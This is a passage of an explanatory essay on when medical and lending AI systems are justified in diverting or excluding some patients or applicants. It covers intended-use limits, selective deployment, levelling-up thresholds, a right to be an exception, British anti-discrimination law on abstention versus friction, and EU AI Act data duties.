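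The items on missing inputs call for a plan, which provides less information than an audit would. Researchers could satisfy them by writing that incomplete records should go to a clinician, but a hospital still wouldn't know how many of its patients this rule would divert, or whether its clinicians would judge those patients more accurately than the model.

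## When turning people away is justified

A clinic that audits its filter learns how many people the filter diverts and how often each pathway is wrong about them. It still has to decide whether it is justified in keeping some patients away from a system that helps others. Philosophers, lawyers and doctors disagree about this, and most clinics have to decide without an audit.

### Staying within the intended use

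A company selling a medical device in the United States must state the device's indications for use, meaning the condition it addresses and the patients it is for. IDx-DR is an AI system that detects diabetic retinopathy without a doctor reading the image. The Food and Drug Administration authorised it in 2018 for people aged 22 or over who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and staff have to use a particular model of camera. American law lets doctors use their own judgement about using a device on other patients, but the company may not promote it for those patients.

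Nobody knows how often a device is wrong about people outside its limits. Goetz, Seedat and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization*, argue that responsible use depends on whether a clinic can trust the prediction, and that models often fail on unfamiliar patients without anyone noticing. A patient the filter diverts at least knows that the AI hasn't cleared her, whereas a worthless "low risk" result may lead her to stop looking for a diagnosis.

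Paragon Health Institute backs this argument with figures on devices already in use. In a study it cites, 60 of 950 AI devices (6.3%) had recalls after approval, and unvalidated devices had more recalls each. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the 182 recalls. In the study of 903 devices, fewer than a third of the clinical evaluations gave results by sex, and about a quarter gave them by age. These figures link recalls to missing validation, but they don't show that the devices failed on patients unlike those in the training data, which is the risk the institute wants to reduce.

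The institute's proposed software is also milder than most input filters, because it would be voluntary and would leave the decision to the doctor. The institute opposes deciding by demographic group alone, because a patient from any group can have an ordinary or an unusual scan. The retina classifier supports that objection, since it did best on a group that supplied 5% of its images.

The intended-use argument has two weak points. First, the fallback pathway's error rate is often also unknown, so a doctor who sets the AI aside may only be replacing one unknown error rate with another. Second, the company chooses the limits of intended use. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) points out that regulators expect a device to be safe and effective for everyone in its intended population. This gives the company a reason to keep that population small.

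### Selective deployment

*The selective deployment of AI in healthcare* (Vandersluis and Savulescu, 2024) defends withholding an AI system from whole groups it serves badly. A developer whose system works well only for some patients can delay it for everyone, release it for everyone, or release it only for the groups it serves well, which the paper calls selective deployment.

Vandersluis and Savulescu's easier case is a tool from Cambridge that predicts how breast cancer will progress under different treatments. The researchers built it from the records of almost a million women and left men out. About one man gets breast cancer for every 100 women, so there was little male data, and men's hormones and symptoms differ, so the female data was a poor guide. The two argue that delaying the tool would have deprived many women of help. Releasing it for men could have led to bad treatment choices,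 and withholding it left them no worse off.

Melanoma is a harder case, because the dark-skinned people left out have often suffered injustice in medicine and elsewhere. The United States has about 100,000 new cases a year, with one dark-skinned patient for every 30 light-skinned ones. Google's DermAssist, a skin app released in Europe in 2021, was developed from a model for 26 conditions. Only 46 of that model's 16,530 training samples, and one of its 4,146 validation samples, came from people with the darkest of six skin types. Google later added data but has published no real-world results, so Vandersluis and Savulescu discuss a hypothetical app that helps light-skinned patients and harms dark-skinned ones.

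They reject releasing such an app for everyone, because it would sacrifice one group's health for another's. They also reject the comparison with an emergency room that refuses Black patients. A hospital could admit those patients tomorrow by changing its policy, but nobody can build an accurate melanoma test without the necessary data. They concede that the distinction isn't sharp, since the data may be missing because nobody tried hard enough to collect them, and that a company as rich as Google could presumably pay for more.

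That leaves delay or selective deployment. To choose between them, Vandersluis and Savulescu draw on the philosopher Derek Parfit, who held that benefits to worse-off people should count for more, but not infinitely more. Delay would deny light-skinned patients a benefit, and it would help dark-skinned patients only if it made the developer collect their data sooner. If the app's errors on dark skin were mostly false alarms, which lead to a specialist's examination, Vandersluis and Savulescu would consider releasing it to everyone with accuracy figures for each group.

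Vandersluis and Savulescu attach conditions to excluding patients. The excluded group's care must not get worse, and doctors should be easier and cheaper for those patients to reach. Patients should learn why they are excluded and when that will change. If developers can't reliably identify the people to exclude, they should delay the system for everyone.

That last condition is hard to meet. A clinic can read a patient's sex from the record, but the patients a model fails on may share something that nobody recorded. Vandersluis and Savulescu suggest using out-of-distribution detectors and uncertainty estimates in such cases, but acknowledge that researchers doubt their reliability. Goetz and colleagues, who include Vandersluis, warn that a detector can fail on the same patients as the model it protects. The detectors tested on intensive-care records were little better than chance at identifying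 patients of unfamiliar ages or ethnic groups. Where detection is that poor and the records provide no simpler rule, Vandersluis and Savulescu's reasoning supports delay.

### What exclusion costs the people excluded

Feldblyum Le Blevennec (2025), in *Selective Deployment of AI in Healthcare*, replies that the excluded group's care may get worse if doctors come to rely on AI for most patients and lose the skill to treat the rest. People with rare diseases are most at risk, since there may never be enough data to include them, and they would then depend on human expertise indefinitely. She argues that using the AI ethically requires preserving this expertise. No experiment on deferral has lasted long enough to test her prediction.

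Exclusion can also remove the incentive to collect the missing data. An app only for light-skinned people would reach about 97% of American melanoma patients, so its maker would gain few customers by including the rest. Vandersluis and Savulescu call this a major practical problem with their proposal. They want regulators to check that each exclusion has a good scientific reason and that the developer carries out a plan to end it, with public money where a company really can't afford to.

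Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Refined Exclusion in Medical AI*, give hospitals a similar role. At each stage of a system's life, a named authority would decide whether to proceed, collect more data or validate further, restrict use, or pause the system. A hospital with too few local patients from a group could restrict the AI's use while it gathers data on them. Lee and colleagues say that finding no significant difference in a small sample is not evidence of safety, so a hospital couldn't lift the restriction just because nothing had gone wrong yet.

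Another objection is that selective deployment assumes developers know whom the AI helps. Gallifant, Bitterman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Ethical debates amidst flawed healthcare artificial intelligence metrics* that the usual performance measures miss much of what happens in practice and lead people to declare systems effective too early. They recommend silent evaluation periods, like the silent run in an audit. If the benefit to the favoured group is doubtful, it does less to justify the unfairness to the people turned away.

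Some writers hold that even a real overall benefit would not be enough to justify turning people away. *Medical artificial intelligence and the right to health* argues that states must also consider who ends up worse off, because international law on the right to health calls for extra attention to people who are already marginalised. On that view, a filter that lowers total errors but raises errors for a disadvantaged group needs more justification than the lower total provides. The argument is weaker against a filter that helps some patients and leaves the others' care unchanged.

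A clinic can sometimes include a badly served group by treating that group's test results differently. *Levelling up as a fair solution in AI enabled cancer screening* (Abdulrahman and Trengove, 2025) uses the example of a bowel cancer test that measures blood in a stool sample and misses more cancers in women. Sweden refers women for further tests at 40 micrograms of blood per gram and men at 80, while Britain set a single threshold of 120. The Swedish programme finds more equal shares of men's and women's cancers, but it also leads to more examinations that find nothing.

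Abdulrahman and Trengove would do the same with AI, but only where a study has shown that the system misses disease in the group, the follow-up test is fairly safe, and a person checks the result. Unlike exclusion, this requires enough data on the group to set its threshold, which would have been hard with 46 training samples. Abdulrahman and Trengove work at the AI division of the drug company GSK, as did Vandersluis and Goetz when they wrote their papers, so much of this debate comes from people at one company.

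### A right to be an exception

In *The Right to Be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022), Sarah Cen and Manish Raghavan argue that nobody should presume a rule suits a particular person just because it is accurate on average. They say a decision-maker should first take care to establish that the person is not an exception. The decision-maker should consider how closely the rule is tailored to the individual, how uncertain its prediction is for that person, and how much harm a wrong decision could cause, and take more care when that harm would be greater.

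An input filter is one way to take that care, but it checks for unusual records, and an exception may have an ordinary one. Joan's neighbour, with her full record and quick prescription, could be an exception too, perhaps because she has a family history of heart disease that the model doesn't use. Under Cen and Raghavan's proposal, passing the filter wouldn't be enough to show that the score suits her.

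Their argument also applies to fallback pathways. A lender that refuses everyone without a credit score is following a cruder rule than the scoring model. If Ruth has a steady income and has never missed her rent, she may be an exception to that rule. Sending her application to a loan officer respects the right only if the officer has the time and authority to find out whether she is.

### Two tracks under British law

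Sargeant and colleagues examine whether a confidence threshold could break British law against discrimination. They measure a model's uncertainty by its entropy,

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p),

where p is the predicted probability that, for example, a borrower will repay. H is 1 when p is 50% and falls to 0 when p is 0% or 100%. A lender that intervenes whenever H is at least 0.72 would intervene on predictions between about 20% and 80%.

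The lender could then use selective abstention, which hides the prediction and leaves the loan officer to decide alone, or selective friction, which shows the officer the prediction with a yellow flag marking it as uncertain. Abstention creates two tracks, one with the AI's help and one without, and groups with less data end up on the unaided track more often.

The Equality Act 2010 covers lending and public services. It defines direct discrimination as treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic such as race, sex, age or disability, and the defendant generally can't justify it. Sargeant and colleagues think an entropy threshold is probably not direct discrimination, because courts have looked for an "exact correspondence" between a rule and the characteristic, as between pregnancy and being female. Entropy depends on many things besides protected characteristics.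 Withholding a melanoma app from people because of their skin colour would be much more closely connected to a protected characteristic, so selective deployment by group could be harder to defend in court than a filter with similar effects. Vandersluis and Savulescu acknowledge that the law in many countries may favour releasing a system to everyone.

The more likely claim is indirect discrimination, which arises when a neutral rule puts people who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage. Sargeant and colleagues argue that a slower and less consistent process is enough of a disadvantage, even before counting wrong decisions. Having a short or patchy record is not a protected characteristic, so Ruth would have no such claim in Britain unless the rule also disadvantaged people who share a protected characteristic with her, such as ethnic origin.

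The lender can still defend the rule as a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. The test has three parts:

1. The aim must be legitimate. Reducing wrong refusals caused by unreliable predictions would probably qualify.
2. The rule must be appropriate, so it has to be rationally connected to the aim. Sending uncertain cases to people must actually reduce wrong decisions.
3. The rule must be reasonably necessary. The lender has to consider less discriminatory ways of achieving the aim, such as recalibrating the model, setting thresholds for each group, or showing the prediction with a warning.

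In the example of groups A and B, the filter raised total errors with the less accurate fallback, so the rule would fail the second part because it defeats its own aim. With the more accurate fallback, the filter lowered total errors, and the dispute would be over whether recalibration would have done as well. A lender that doesn't know how many of its refused applicants would have repaid can't easily show which case applies, and Sargeant and colleagues say the decision-maker has the burden of proving necessity.

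The article concludes that friction is legally preferable, because everyone stays on the same track and the officer still has the prediction. Friction could still fail the test if flags led officers to refuse more people from protected groups. The article is a reading of statutes and cases, and its authors believe it is the first on this question, so a court might disagree.

It is uncertain how friction affects the quality of decisions. Sargeant and colleagues cite a study in which most people who overrode an algorithm did no better than chance or favoured groups that were already better off. They present it as evidence about lenders, but the study followed American judges deciding on bail. They also describe a case in which Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to see a reoffending score at sentencing if it came with five written warnings. They doubt that the warnings make judges sceptical,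 because people tend to stay close to a number they have seen.

The experiment on treating respiratory failure supports the same conclusion. Clinicians did slightly worse when they saw a wrong prediction than when the system withheld it, so the legally safer design could lead to more mistakes. But the experiment withheld only wrong predictions. Many uncertain predictions are right, and hiding those removes information that might have helped.

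A warning is also not always possible, because it has to accompany a prediction. A model that requires cholesterol can't make a prediction for Joan unless the surgery estimates her value. The surgery would then have to decide whether a prediction based on that estimate, with a warning, serves her better than the nurse's list. The reasoning about neutral rules would also apply to a completeness check that mostly stopped people of one ethnic group or age.

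Public bodies must also meet the public sector equality duty. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had broken it by failing to investigate whether its facial recognition software was biased. The finding did not require proof of bias. By the same logic, an NHS hospital should find out whom a filter diverts before buying the system behind it. Private lenders have no equivalent duty.

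Data protection law gives organisations another reason to involve people in decisions, but it encourages their presence more than their careful judgement. Since the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, Britain allows fully automated decisions by default unless they rely on sensitive data such as health records. People affected can contest these decisions and ask for a human to intervene. Those safeguards don't apply if a human was meaningfully involved in the decision. A lender that uses a confidence threshold to divert cases might therefore have officers who decide those cases carefully but approve the AI's answers on the rest without checking them. Sargeant and colleagues recommend that officers record why they agreed or disagreed with each prediction.

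### The EU's rules on data

Two duties in the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, can push organisations toward filtering. Both apply to "high-risk" systems, which include credit scoring and many medical devices. One of them, Article 10, requires the developer's training, validation and testing data to be relevant to the system's intended purpose and sufficiently representative of the people it is meant for. A developer with too little data on older patients can collect more, or it can declare that the system is only for people under 70. The second option is usually cheaper, but it makes older patients ineligible because the developer lacks data on them.

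Article 26(4) requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to ensure that input data are relevant and sufficiently representative in view of the system's intended purpose, to the extent that it controls those data. "Representative" normally describes a collection of records, so it is unclear how a hospital should apply it to a single patient. A cautious hospital might refuse any record that is incomplete or unlike the training data. It could also meet the duty by improving the input, as the Hamburg eye service did when it retook poor photographs on the spot. Joan's surgery could likewise book her another blood test.

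Under the 2024 text of the EU AI Act, the rules for uses such as credit scoring apply from August 2, 2026, and the rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices apply from August 2, 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028 at the latest, so the original dates are not a reliable guide to when a lender or hospital must comply.
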